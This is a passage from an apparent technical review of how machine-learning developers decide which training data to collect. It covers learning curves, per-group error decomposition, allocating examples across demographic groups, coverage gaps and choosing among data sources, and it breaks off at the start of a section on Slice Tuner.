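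New examples are rarely free. When an unlabelled example cost three times as much as a label, an example with one label cost four units and one with five labels cost eight, so the same money bought twice as many examples if each had only one label. Even so, with labellers who were right 60% of the time, five labels per example gave more accurate models on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

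It also helps to choose which examples to relabel. Selecting those whose labels conflict works poorly, because it favours an example with 600 positive and 400 negative labels, whose true answer is practically certain, and never relabels one with three matching wrong labels. Sheng and colleagues did better by combining the uncertainty in the answer, given the number of labels on each side, with the model's uncertainty. With labellers who were right 60% of the time, this gave an average accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 73.7% for spreading the extra labels evenly.

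All the label errors in these experiments were random, but real errors often follow a pattern. If most annotators mistake cheetahs for jaguars, collecting more votes on each photograph will confirm the wrong label, and training on more photographs labelled by the same people will reinforce the mistake in the model.

Similar ideas apply to errors in the rest of the data. ActiveClean, a system that Roh and colleagues review, suggests which records an analyst should clean next, based on how likely they are to be wrong and how much fixing them would improve the model. The effect on the model matters because, as Whang and colleagues report, correcting every well-defined error in a dataset does not necessarily make the model more accurate, and cleaning can sometimes do harm.

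### Learning curves and the decision to buy more

A learning curve shows a model's error as a function of the number of training examples. Tae and Whang describe three stretches. With very few examples the model is more or less guessing. Then comes a long stretch in which each addition helps, but by less than the one before. Finally the curve flattens, and more data of the same kind no longer help. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) found that a simple formula fits well:

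error(n) = α + η × n^γ,

where γ is negative. The term α is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and the rest is the part that more data can remove.

Suppose a model trained on 1,000 examples has an error rate of 10%, more data can never remove 4 points of that error, and γ is −0.5. Four times as much data halves the removable part, so 4,000 examples give an error rate of 7% and 16,000 give 5.5%. At $1 an example, the first 3,000 additional examples cost $1,000 for each point of error removed, and the next 12,000 cost $8,000 a point. A developer who knows what a point is worth can decide when to stop buying examples. Reaching 3% would take a different model, better labels or more information about each case.

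Developers draw the curve by training the model on parts of the data they already have, say a tenth, a fifth and a half, and then extend it to larger datasets. The extension is less reliable than it looks. In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) studied a model that needed 900,000 ImageNet pictures to reach 67% accuracy. Curves fitted to the first 600,000 pictures predicted the accuracy at 900,000 to within 1 to 6%, but misjudged the number of pictures needed by 120,000 to 310,000. Where a curve is nearly flat, a small error in the predicted accuracy causes a large error in the estimated number of pictures. Mahmood and colleagues advised collecting data in up to five rounds and redrawing the curve after each.

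The same team went further in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) and put a price on falling short. Their example is a start-up that will lose $1 million in profit unless its software for detecting objects on the road reaches a target score within five years. Each labelled image costs about $1. If there is only one chance to buy, the start-up should choose the number of images q that minimises

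cost per image × (q − images it already has) + penalty × (chance that q is too few).

It is best to stop buying images when the next one costs as much as it is expected to save. If an image costs $1 and missing the target costs $1 million, that point comes when the next image has a one-in-a-million chance of being the one that reaches the target. At those odds, 10,000 images cost $10,000 and cut the risk of losing $1 million by one percentage point, which is also worth $10,000. The method estimates this chance by fitting many curves to resampled results and measuring how widely their predictions vary. In tests on image tasks, it roughly halved the risk of missing the target compared with relying on a single curve.

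Error also doesn't always fall smoothly as data are added. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) presents detailed learning curves for many learning methods on 265 datasets, mostly tables of the kind that businesses keep. About 14% of the curves broke the expected pattern significantly, either because the error rose at some point as data were added or because the gains did not shrink steadily. This happened in 1.5% of the curves for decision trees and 28% of those for a basic type of neural network. A developer who sees the error rise after buying data therefore can't be sure that the new data were bad.

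Recent work extends the same reasoning from how much to buy to what to buy. *Physical AI* (2026), writing about robots, proposes choosing whichever option has the highest

expected improvement in performance / cost,

whether that is a new site, more demonstrations by a human operator, simulated scenes or better calibration of the equipment. Nobody can calculate this exactly before training, so the choice has to prove itself afterwards, when developers retrain the robot and test it. *Mapping on a Budget* (2025) applied cost-aware choice to places, including where to take soil samples in Togo. Choosing sites with both cost and likely usefulness in mind gave better maps than spending more on the standard sampling plan, though the advantage shrank as hard-to-reach regions became more expensive.

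### Why aim for the average?

The case for making accuracy the goal rests partly on convenience. A developer can measure average accuracy with one test set, without asking anyone's race, age or income. The developer also doesn't have to decide which groups count or which of several conflicting definitions of fairness to adopt. Those decisions are as much political as technical, and engineers have no special authority to make them.

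Better data can also help groups that nobody targeted. In the earlier example, a model had a 4% error on group A, which supplied 900 of its training examples, and 24% on group B, which supplied 100. Suppose each group has its own learning curve with a γ of −0.5, and that the permanent error is 2% for A and 4% for B. A developer who knows nothing about the groups collects four times as much data in the same proportions. Group A's error falls to 3% and group B's to 14%. The average error drops from 6% to 4.1%, and the gap between the groups narrows from 20 points to 11. The small group gains most because it is on the steeper part of its curve.

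Under the same assumptions, a collector who cares only about the average might even favour group B. Another 300 examples from B would lower the average error by one point, while 300 from A would lower it by about a quarter of a point. Although a point of error in group A counts for nine times as much in the average, removing a point of error in group B takes far fewer examples.

The research on collecting for accuracy mostly does not address how often real data behave like this. Sheng, Ratner, Zhou and their colleagues all report accuracy for whole tasks or datasets, not for groups of people. The good outcome in the example also depends on whether group B's error is still falling as data are added and whether its labels are about as good as group A's. An average does not show either. If annotators consistently misread B's cases, four times as much data would contain four times as many of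 the same mistakes. The developer who quadrupled the whole dataset paid for 3,000 new examples, of which only 300 came from group B. Those 300 alone would have brought B's error down to 14% for a tenth of the price, but only a collector who had recorded each person's group could have known to buy them.

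## The case for collecting with groups and changing conditions in view

Collecting more examples from a group that a model serves badly lowers the error for that group only if a shortage of examples is keeping it high. Theorists have worked out how to distinguish this cause from others and how many examples to then collect from each group. The same reasoning applies to data from different hospitals, cameras and seasons.

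### Where a group's errors come from

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) objected in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* that most methods for making a model fairer also make it less accurate. In medicine, for example, equalising error rates by randomising some predictions would mean knowingly giving some patients worse predictions. They proposed finding out why the model does worse on one group before changing it, and split each group's error into three parts.

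Noise (N) is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the recorded information. If two patients have identical records and only one of them dies, no model can be right about both. Bias (B), which here does not mean prejudice, is the error that comes from using an unsuitable kind of model, such as a straight line for a relationship that curves. Variance (V) is the error that comes from chance differences in the training sample. Models trained on different samples of the same population make different predictions, and they usually differ more when the samples are small.

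A group's expected error is N + B + V, so the error gap between groups 0 and 1 is

|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

Suppose a hospital's model is wrong for 8% of patients in group A and 18% in group B. The table gives two possible explanations for this 10-point gap and shows what happens under each if the hospital collects four times as many examples from group B. The table assumes that variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples and that the new data leave group A's error unchanged.

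| | Noise | Bias | Variance | Error now | Error with 4 × B's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4% | 2% | 2% | 8% | 8% |
| Group B, if the gap is variance | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Group B, if the gap is noise | 14% | 2% | 2% | 18% | 16.5% |

If the gap comes from variance, the new examples shrink it from 10 points to 1. If it comes mostly from noise, they shrink it only to 8.5 points, and even unlimited data would leave a gap of 8. To get below that, the hospital would have to record something more informative about group B's patients, such as laboratory results, or correct their labels if many of the recorded outcomes are wrong.

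Chen and colleagues proved that when noise differs between two groups, no model can be expected to have equal error rates on them unless it gets additional information or has more bias or variance than the best possible predictor. In the second case above, the best possible predictor would make errors on 4% of group A and 14% of group B. Without additional information, the hospital could close that gap only by raising group A's error rate by 10 percentage points.

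The three parts do not always simply add up. For yes-or-no predictions, variance subtracts from the error on any case that the typical model gets wrong, because a model that gives a different answer is then right. More data can therefore raise the error on such cases by making the models agree on the wrong answer.

A developer can estimate variance by retraining the model on resampled data and measuring how much its predictions change, but noise and bias are hard to measure when each example has many features. Chen and colleagues instead drew a separate learning curve for each group and used its estimated end point to gauge the error that more data could not remove. The gap between two groups' curves may shrink, reappear in the other direction and then shrink again, so results from a single round of collection can be misleading.

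### Incomes, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tried this analysis on three prediction tasks, the first of which was predicting high incomes in the Adult census dataset. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between men and women in false negatives (high earners the model missed) by 40%. But with the full dataset, the false positive rate was 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women, and the fitted curves implied that a gap of about 8 points would remain even with unlimited data. A collector could therefore expect more examples to narrow the gap in false negatives but not the gap in false positives.

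Chen and colleagues' search for badly served subgroups also suggested what to record. Among people in executive or managerial jobs, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In other jobs, the rates were 54.3% for women and 46.1% for men. They thought that the broad "managerial" category might explain men's pay better than women's, in which case more detailed job categories could help.

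The second task was to predict deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients in Boston from notes written in their first 48 hours. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate although they made up only 3% of the data, compared with 71% for white patients, so a group's size alone was a poor guide to how accurate the model was for that group. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and the learning curves suggested that adding more patients would not help. Chen and colleagues recommended collecting laboratory results and fuller medical histories for cancer patients instead.

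The third task, predicting star ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews, gave the clearest support for collecting by group. Reviews of books by women made up 18% of the data, and the model's mean squared error was 0.358 on these and 0.224 on reviews of books by men. Chen and colleagues then fixed the number of reviews of books by men at 1,939 and increased the number for books by women from a tenth of that to an equal number. The error on books by women fell far below the error on books by men.

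The curves Chen and colleagues fitted are less convincing here. They imply that with unlimited data the remaining error would be about 0.001 for both groups, which would mean predicting ratings almost perfectly from the text. That is hard to believe, since two readers can write much the same review and give different ratings. Chen and colleagues also warn that the end point of a learning curve is difficult to estimate. The experiment that changed the mix of reviews is better evidence because it did not depend on the end point.

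Variance can also make a gap look larger than it is. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 models on resampled versions of each of several fairness datasets. One was COMPAS, which records whether US defendants reoffended. For nearly a quarter of the people in its test set, two of these models were about as likely to disagree as to agree. Individual models had very different error rates for each racial group, but with logistic regression the average gap in false positives was only 2.1 percentage points. Once Cooper and colleagues allowed for this variation, the gaps nearly disappeared on all but two of the datasets, one of them an older version of Adult.

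A developer should therefore measure the gap across many trained models before paying for new data to close it. Combining the models' votes may also remove some of the variance without more data. But part of the improvement that Cooper and colleagues report comes from declining to predict when the models disagree. With one common type of model, the simpler version of their method would have declined to predict for almost half of the people in the COMPAS test set.

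*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and He, 2023) similarly separates unfairness that comes from developers' choices from unfairness inherent in the data. Existing fairness methods removed the first kind well on standard tabular datasets. They left considerable room for improvement on the second kind when values were missing, a problem that more complete records might solve.

### How many examples each group should supply

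If variance is the problem, the collector has to decide how to divide a budget of n examples among the groups. Rolf and colleagues assumed that the error on group g follows

σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ,

where n_g is the number of examples from that group. The first term is error that only the group's own examples can reduce, the second is error that examples from any group can reduce, and δ is the error that remains with unlimited data. The exponents p and q set how quickly the first two terms shrink.

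For instance, suppose income affects loan size in the same way in two groups, but one group borrows a fixed amount more. Examples from both groups help estimate the effect of income, so the error in that estimate depends on n. Only a group's own examples help estimate its usual level of borrowing, so the error in that estimate depends on n_g. For this kind of model, Rolf and colleagues derived a first term proportional to 1/n_g, which corresponds to p = 1.

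Average error counts each group's error in proportion to its share of the population, γ. With n fixed, only the first term depends on how the collector divides the budget. If the last example from group B lowers the average more than the last example from group A, the collector can improve the average by swapping one of A's for one of B's. The best allocation is the point at which no such swap helps, which means that

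γ × σ² × p × α^(−p−1)

is the same for every group, where α is the group's share of the training data. Solving for α gives Rolf and colleagues' result:

α is proportional to (γ × σ²)^(1/(p+1)).

Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population, σ² is the same for both groups, and p = 1. The exponent is then one half, so each group's best share of the data is proportional to the square root of its population share. The square roots of 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.316 and 0.949, so the minority's best share is 0.316 / (0.316 + 0.949), or 25% of the data.

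The next table shows the first term of the error for 1,000 examples, with σ² set at 20.

| Minority's share of the data | Minority | Majority | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 2.1% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 20% | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| 25% | 8% | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 4% | 4% | 4.0% |

Moving from a proportional sample to the best allocation cuts the minority's error by 12 points, raises the majority's by less than half a point, and lowers the average error by a fifth. An equal split gives the same average error as a proportional sample, and every minority share between 10% and 50% gives a lower one.

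Favouring a small group can also improve average performance, as the earlier example of groups A and B suggested, which removes one reason for leaving small groups out of a dataset. Rolf and colleagues proved that if all groups have the same σ² and p, any group with no more than an equal share of the population should get at least its population share of the data.

In that example, where p = 0.5, B's best share is 34%. With the total still at 1,000 examples, that share would lower the average error from 6% to 5.4%. Group B's error would fall from 24% to about 15%, and group A's would rise from 4% to 4.3%.

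### The assumptions behind the result

The 25% figure assumes that σ² is equal in the two groups. If the minority's σ² were a ninth of the majority's, perhaps because its cases were more alike, the best share would be 10%, and a still lower σ² would reduce it further. The formula also assumes that every example costs the same, but people from small groups are often harder to find.

The exponent p must also be the same for every group. When Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to real data, p often differed between groups. On the Adult dataset, they estimated it at about 0.02 for women and 0.21 for men, though they warn that quite different values can fit the same data. When the exponents differ, the best allocation generally changes with the size of the dataset, so a plan that suits 1,000 examples may not suit 100,000.

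A different theory gives a less generous answer for small groups. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, studied a single linear model that has to serve two groups, as US lending law is commonly understood to require. When the developer already knows how applicants' characteristics vary within each group, their rule is roughly

n₁ / n₂ = (weight of group 1 × its noise) / (weight of group 2 × its noise),

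with a further adjustment for how much people's characteristics vary within each group. Here noise means the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that the characteristics do not explain. The rule resembles one that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 for dividing a survey's budget among parts of a population.

Under this rule, if the groups have the same noise and the same spread of characteristics, a minority with a tenth of the population gets a tenth of the examples, rather than the quarter it would get under Rolf and colleagues' formula. Reducing a mistake in estimating the minority's pattern is worth less here because the mistake enters the shared model with a weight of only one tenth. If the developer gives both groups equal weight, each group should supply the same number of examples. Fallah and colleagues also recommend more equal numbers when the groups follow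 very different patterns and the developer does not know how their characteristics vary.

Over-representing a minority thus helps the average only if the model needs to learn something about that minority that it can't learn from everyone else. Otherwise, over-representation is justified only if we give the minority's errors extra weight.

Some groups seem to need few examples of their own. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave partly trained models further training on datasets of a fixed size, varying one group's share from 0 to 100%. On chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was about the same whether all or none of the new images came from them. On skin images, the model was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source if the new data included none from that source.

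Alloula and colleagues found that a group's share mattered more when the partly trained model represented the groups differently in its internal calculations. The models had already trained on a random part of the original data and had probably seen some older patients before the experiment began, so the results do not show that a model can do without a group altogether.

### From groups to changing conditions

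The groups of skin images differed in where the pictures came from, not in who the patients were. Rolf and colleagues' formula works just as well for groups like these, which can be hospitals, types of camera or seasons. The share of cases from each group may change after training.

Suppose a share q_g of future cases comes from group g, on which the model's error rate is E_g. The model's overall error will be

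q₁ × E₁ + q₂ × E₂ + … + q_k × E_k.

The overall error is a weighted average of the groups' error rates, so it cannot be higher than the largest of them, and it equals that rate if every case comes from the worst-served group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact to replace the goal of protecting against every possible change in the mix of groups with the simpler goal of minimizing the worst-group error. For the model with error rates of 4% and 24%, no change in the mix can push the overall error above 24%. If new examples lower the worse rate to 14%, the overall error can be no higher than 14%.

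The same data collection can therefore serve both fairness and robustness. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies this idea to patients grouped by which combination of medical tests they have had. Doctors may order different tests as clinical practice changes, so a combination that is rare in the training data may become common. By collecting more of those cases now, a hospital improves care for current patients and prepares for the change.

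Sagawa and colleagues also showed that average accuracy can be a poor predictor of performance after such a change. They built a dataset of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A standard model correctly classified 97.3% of test pictures drawn from the same mix, but only 60.0% of those in the group where it did worst. When the task was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The smallest group in that dataset was blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training pictures.

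Both models had classified at least 99.9% of the training pictures correctly even in their worst groups, so the failures appeared only on new pictures. Sagawa and colleagues reduced these failures without collecting more pictures of waterbirds on land, an obvious remedy. They used group distributionally robust optimisation and limited how closely the models could fit the training data. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% for birds and 86.7% for hair colour, and average accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

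Minimising worst-group error can be too cautious if some mixes of users will never occur. Of the models compared earlier, the one with error rates of 8% on group A and 14% on group B makes fewer mistakes overall than the one with 13% on both, unless group B exceeds 83% of users. A lender who expects B's share to stay below half would do better with the first model, unless equal treatment of the groups is a goal in itself.

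Preparing for a new mix does not require exactly equal numbers from every group either. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated an idealised model's accuracy for each of thousands of training mixes of four groups, always testing it on equal numbers from each group. Perfectly balanced training data gave 92.1% accuracy, but a tenth of the mixes gave more than 91.8%, including some that were far from balanced. They also found that the change in the mix that improves accuracy fastest does not always lead towards balance. This flexibility is useful when the last few examples needed for perfect balance would be very expensive.

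Theorists now often treat fairness to groups and robustness to a changing mix as one problem, called multi-distribution learning. The goal is a single model that does nearly as well as possible on whichever of several populations it serves worst. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, concluded that this is no harder than learning from one population, as measured by how the number of examples needed grows. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) points out that deciding in advance how many examples to collect from each group can waste data, because nobody yet knows which groups will be hard to learn. A collector may therefore have to adjust the plan during collection.

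### Conditions that nobody has named or sampled

The guarantee for changing mixes assumes that cases within each group stay the same. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) calls a change in the mix of groups a group shift and notes that methods based on predefined groups offer no guarantee when a new group appears. They also offer none when a hospital replaces its scanner, because the model's error rate at that hospital may change even if its share of patients does not. Noisy sensors and deliberate tampering can also raise error rates within a group.

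*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) describes a sensitive group in fairness research as playing much the same role as an environment, such as a hospital, in robustness research. However, a developer concerned with fairness can usually list the groups in advance, while a robust model may have to work in an environment that was not in its training data.

Training can help groups that nobody has named, as long as the data contain them. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) presents a method that limits the error on the worst-served part of the population above a chosen minimum size, without knowing who belongs to it. If a tenth of a collection of street photographs showed fog, the method could protect performance in fog even if nobody had labelled the weather.

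It could not help with snow if every photograph was taken in summer. Rolf and colleagues' formula would not help either, because it applies only to groups that already have some minimum number of examples. To learn how a model performs in snow, someone has to anticipate snow and photograph it.

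## Methods that decide which groups to collect from

To divide a budget among groups with a formula, someone must first choose the groups, find sources that contain them and estimate how quickly each group's error falls with more data. Researchers have written algorithms for each step. Some only count how many examples of each kind a dataset contains. Others compare the prices and contents of different sources, or train the model repeatedly and buy data where it is likely to reduce errors.

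### Finding and filling gaps in coverage

Groups that each look large enough can have very few members in common. Shahbazi and colleagues point out that a medical dataset balanced by age may still contain very few pregnant people over 40. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) formulated the search for such gaps as a computational problem in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*.

A pattern fixes the values of some attributes and leaves the rest open. "Women" and "rural women" are both patterns. A pattern's coverage is the number of records that match it. The collector chooses a threshold, and any pattern with fewer matching records is uncovered. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 people records only sex and place of residence, and the threshold is 30.

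| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| Urban | 288 | 512 | 800 |
| All | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The table shows all nine patterns, including the one that leaves both attributes unspecified. Women and rural residents each pass the threshold easily. Only rural women fall below it, and 18 more records of rural women would be enough to reach it.

If the dataset also recorded age, rural women over 60 and rural women under 60 would each fall short too, since there are only 12 rural women in total. The collector would learn nothing new from listing them separately. Asudeh and colleagues therefore look only for maximal uncovered patterns, which are uncovered patterns that become covered if any one of their conditions is dropped.

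Finding the groups to collect from by counting every pattern is slow. Each yes-or-no attribute in a pattern can be yes, no or unspecified, so d attributes produce 3^d patterns, or about 1.6 million for 13 attributes. In Asudeh and colleagues' experiments, the method that counts every pattern never finished within the time limit.

Their fastest algorithm, DeepDiver, uses the fact that adding a condition can never increase a count. It starts with everyone and adds conditions one by one until the count drops below the threshold. In the example with age, it might go from everyone to women, then to women over 60, and then to rural women over 60, of whom there are 4. It then drops one condition at a time to see whether a broader pattern is also uncovered. "Rural women" is uncovered, with 12 records, so DeepDiver moves there. Dropping either remaining condition gives a covered pattern, so "rural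 women" is maximal. DeepDiver then looks for gaps elsewhere, ignoring every narrower version of that pattern, because none can be maximal, and every broader version, because all are covered.

No algorithm can always be quick, because the list of gaps can itself be very long. Asudeh and colleagues prove this with an artificial dataset of n records and n yes-or-no attributes, in which each record has a single "yes" and no two records have it in the same place. With n = 20 and a threshold of 11, a pattern that requires "no" on ten attributes excludes ten records and matches the other ten, so it is uncovered. Removing any one of those conditions makes it match 11 records, which is enough. Each of the 184,756 ways to choose ten attributes out of 20 therefore gives a separate maximal gap. In this construction, the number of gaps grows exponentially with n.

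Real data can also have more gaps than a collector could fill. In a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes and a threshold of 50, Asudeh and colleagues found several thousand maximal gaps. Most involved five or six conditions, and fewer than 40 involved two. They suggest that collectors aim only to cover every combination of, say, two attributes, and that a domain expert rule out impossible combinations such as pregnant men.

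One new record can help fill several gaps. If the dataset needs 18 more rural women and 10 more women over 80, adding 10 rural women over 80 and 8 other rural women would fill both gaps with 18 records instead of 28. Finding the smallest set of additions is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Asudeh and colleagues use a greedy rule that picks the combination of attributes that counts toward the most unfilled gaps, crosses those gaps off and repeats. The result may be larger than the smallest possible set, by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of gaps.

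### What coverage did for Hispanic women

Asudeh and colleagues applied the method to 6,889 people in the COMPAS records of US defendants, using sex, age, race and marital status. Each value on its own, such as "widowed" or "Hispanic", had at least ten records, but the method still found 65 maximal gaps at a threshold of ten, 19 of which involved only two attributes. The data included two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended repeatedly, so a model might learn to treat other widowed Hispanic people as high risk.

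To cover all realistic pairs of attributes, the greedy rule selected five kinds of people to add. One was widowed Hispanic people aged between 20 and 40. Adding them fills more than one gap at once, but they are rare. The method minimises the number of additions, regardless of how hard each person is to find.

Asudeh and colleagues then tested whether filling a gap makes a model more accurate. Of the 100 Hispanic women in the data, they set aside 20 for testing and trained decision trees on everyone else plus 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the remaining Hispanic women. The task was to predict whether a person had reoffended, judged from the number of prior offences. With no Hispanic women in the training data, the model was right about fewer than half of those in the test. Accuracy for this group rose as more were added, and the gains slowed at around 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76% throughout,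 so measuring it alone would have missed both the poor predictions for Hispanic women and the improvement.

The test group had only 20 women, so each accounts for five percentage points, and chance alone would typically shift an accuracy of 50% by about 11 points. The direction of the result is believable, but the levelling-off at 40 is weak evidence for any particular threshold.

Coverage guarantees each group a minimum number of examples, but groups with the same number can have very different error rates. When Asudeh and colleagues removed all women of "other races" from the training data, the model classified 39% of them correctly, compared with about 59% of men of other races when those men were removed. They attributed the difference to the men's greater similarity to people still in the data. A group that resembles the rest of the data may therefore need few examples of its own, but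 one that follows its own pattern may need far more than the threshold.

The usual threshold of about 30 also comes from a simpler task. Asudeh and colleagues take it from a statistical rule of thumb and cite advice that survey researchers include 20 to 50 people from each minor subgroup. That may be enough to roughly estimate a group's average opinion, but a model has to learn to predict an outcome from a combination of many characteristics. Group B in the report's running example had 100 training examples, so it would have passed a coverage check with a threshold of 30, yet its error rate was 24%.

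### Choosing which sources to buy from

A collector who knows which groups are missing from a dataset still has to find sources that include them. *Towards Distribution-aware Query Answering in Data Markets* (Asudeh and Nargesian, 2022) gives the example of a company that wants 1,000 breast cancer monitoring records from Chicago, with at least 30% positive results and at least 20% Black patients. Several hospitals could supply records, but their patient mixes differ, and cleaning and combining the data also costs money.

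*Tailoring Data Source Distributions for Fairness-aware Data Integration* (Nargesian, Asudeh and Jagadish, 2021) formulates this task as a problem called distribution tailoring. The collector states how many records are needed from each group, then repeatedly chooses a source and pays its price to draw one record. Records from a group that already has enough may go unused. The aim is to meet all the targets at the lowest expected cost.

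Suppose source A charges $1 per record, and 5% of its records come from a minority group. Source B charges $3, and its share is 30%. Let F be the expected cost of getting one minority record from A. The collector pays $1, and 95% of the time is back at the start, so

F = 1 + 0.95 × F, which gives F = $20.

The expected cost of a record from a group is the source's price per record divided by the group's share of that source. A minority record from B costs $3 / 0.30 = $10 on average, so B is cheaper for minority records despite its higher price. Majority records cost about $1.05 each from A and $4.29 from B.

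When the collector needs records from several groups, a draw that fails to produce one group may still produce another. Chang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Data distribution tailoring revisited*, give the exact solution for sources whose mixes are known. For each possible set of remaining needs, the collector picks the source with the lowest value of

price + (chance of a useful record × expected cost afterwards) + (chance of a useless record × expected cost now),

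where the middle term is a sum over the groups still needed. A computer can work backwards from the point at which nothing more is needed, but it has to consider every combination of remaining needs. For 250 records from each of four groups, that is about 4 billion combinations.

Faster rules save somewhat less. Nargesian and colleagues' original strategy focused on getting minority records as cheaply as possible, because these are hardest to find. Chang and colleagues, including all three original researchers, found that this can be wasteful when many majority records are also needed. The next table shows why, using the two sources above and a target of 100 minority and 900 majority records, and assuming that each source yields exactly its average share.

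| Plan | Draws from A | Draws from B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only A | 2,000 | 0 | $2,000 |
| Fill the minority target from B, then use A | 702 | 333 | $1,702 |
| Fill the majority target from A, then use B | 947 | 175 | $1,474 |
| Best combination | 800 | 200 | $1,400 |

Collecting the minority group first wastes the minority records that source A later provides. Chang and colleagues' improved rule, RatioColl, accounts for both how rare each group is and how many of its records are still missing.

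Often the collector does not know what each source contains, so each purchase both adds a record and reveals something about the source. Small samples can mislead. In ten draws, source B has a 15% chance of yielding at most one minority record, and source A has a 40% chance of yielding at least one. Computer scientists call this kind of choice a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler deciding which of several slot machines to play.

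Nargesian and colleagues' method for unknown sources gives a higher reward for records from groups that are rare in the population, so it requires each group's share of the population, for instance from a census. Chang and colleagues' method doesn't need these shares. It usually draws from the source that looks best so far and sometimes tries one at random, less and less often over time. They prove that the average loss per draw from choosing the wrong source shrinks towards zero as the number of draws grows.

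Some target mixes can't be reached without discarding data. Any mixture of A and B contains between 5% and 30% minority records. To get 500 records from each group, the collector would have to buy about 1,667 records from B for $5,000 and throw away 667 of them. *Achieving Representative Data via Convex Hull Feasibility Sampling Algorithms* (Niss, Sun and Tewari, 2022) therefore tests early whether the available sources can produce the desired mix. With two groups, the collector samples until it is clear either that one source's share is above the target and another's is below it, so a suitable mixture exists, or that every source's share is on the same side of the target. In simulations, methods that concentrated on the most informative sources needed fewer samples to decide this than drawing equally from all of them.

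Distribution tailoring can ensure that a dataset meets its targets for each group, including combinations such as non-white women. But it treats all records from a group as equally useful. If source B is a specialist hospital, its minority patients may differ from those the model will be used for, and 100 of their records could improve the model less than 100 records from more representative patients.

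### Judging sources by the model they produce

*SourceSplice* (Singh, 2025) evaluates a combination of sources by the model trained on it. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since 15 sources can be combined in 2^15 = 32,768 ways. SourceSplice instead starts with a promising set and calculates how much worse the result would be without each source in the set, and how much better it would be with each source outside it. It then swaps the least useful sources in the set for the most useful ones outside, keeps the best set found, and repeats this for sets of different sizes.

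To test the method on fairness, Singh treated 15 US states as separate sources of census data. One task was to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the score combined accuracy with the difference between men's and women's true positive rates (the share of actual high earners whom the model identifies). The other was to predict who had public health insurance, with race as the sensitive attribute. Singh also scored every possible combination of states to see how close each method came to the best combination.

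SourceSplice found the best combination of states on the income task and one better than 99.997% of combinations on the insurance task. On the income task, it had to train 128 models, compared with 512 for Singh's other method, SourceGrasp. Adding states in random order reached a set better than 98.6% of combinations on the income task but only 74.5% on the insurance task.

These percentiles rank the combinations but don't show how large the remaining gap between groups was. If most combinations have similar gaps, even the best may be little fairer than a typical one. Singh also set the cost of every source to zero in this test, although the method allows for costs. The available sources limit how good the search's results can be, and the search must retrain the model many times, which would take a lot of compute for a large model.

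### Buying for the worst-served group

A simpler way to use the model's errors is to collect more data from whichever group the model currently serves worst. Jacob Abernethy and colleagues proposed one such method in 2020, which Niss and colleagues describe. With probability p, the collector draws the next example from the group with the highest loss, and otherwise draws it at random from the whole population. The collector then updates the model and repeats. A similar method by Shubhanshu Shekhar and colleagues gives the worst-served group a larger share of a fixed budget, aiming to make the worst-group error as low as possible.

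In the running example, group A starts with 900 examples and a 4% error rate, and group B starts with 100 examples and a 24% error rate. The table compares four ways of collecting 3,000 more examples, using the same learning curves as before.

| Purchases | New from A | New from B | Error, A | Error, B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the population | 2,700 | 300 | 3.0% | 14.0% | 4.1% |
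| The same number from each group | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3.2% | 9.0% | 3.8% |
| Enough to make the groups equal in size | 1,100 | 1,900 | 3.3% | 8.5% | 3.9% |
| Always from the worst-served group | 0 | 3,000 | 4.0% | 7.6% | 4.4% |

Always buying for the worst-served group gives B its lowest error but also the highest average error, which is why the random element matters. With p set at one half, about 1,650 of the new examples would come from group B, and the result would be close to that of equal purchases. In this example, equal purchases happen to give almost the lowest average error of any division.

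The rule is based on how high a group's error is and doesn't account for whether more data can lower it. At the hospital whose records lacked the information needed to predict group B's outcomes, a collector following this rule would keep buying the same kind of records instead of paying for laboratory results.

### Slice Tuner

Tae and Whang designed Slice Tuner to buy data for the groups where learning curves predict the greatest benefit. They call each group a slice and define unfairness as the average absolute difference between a model's loss on each slice and its loss on the whole dataset.

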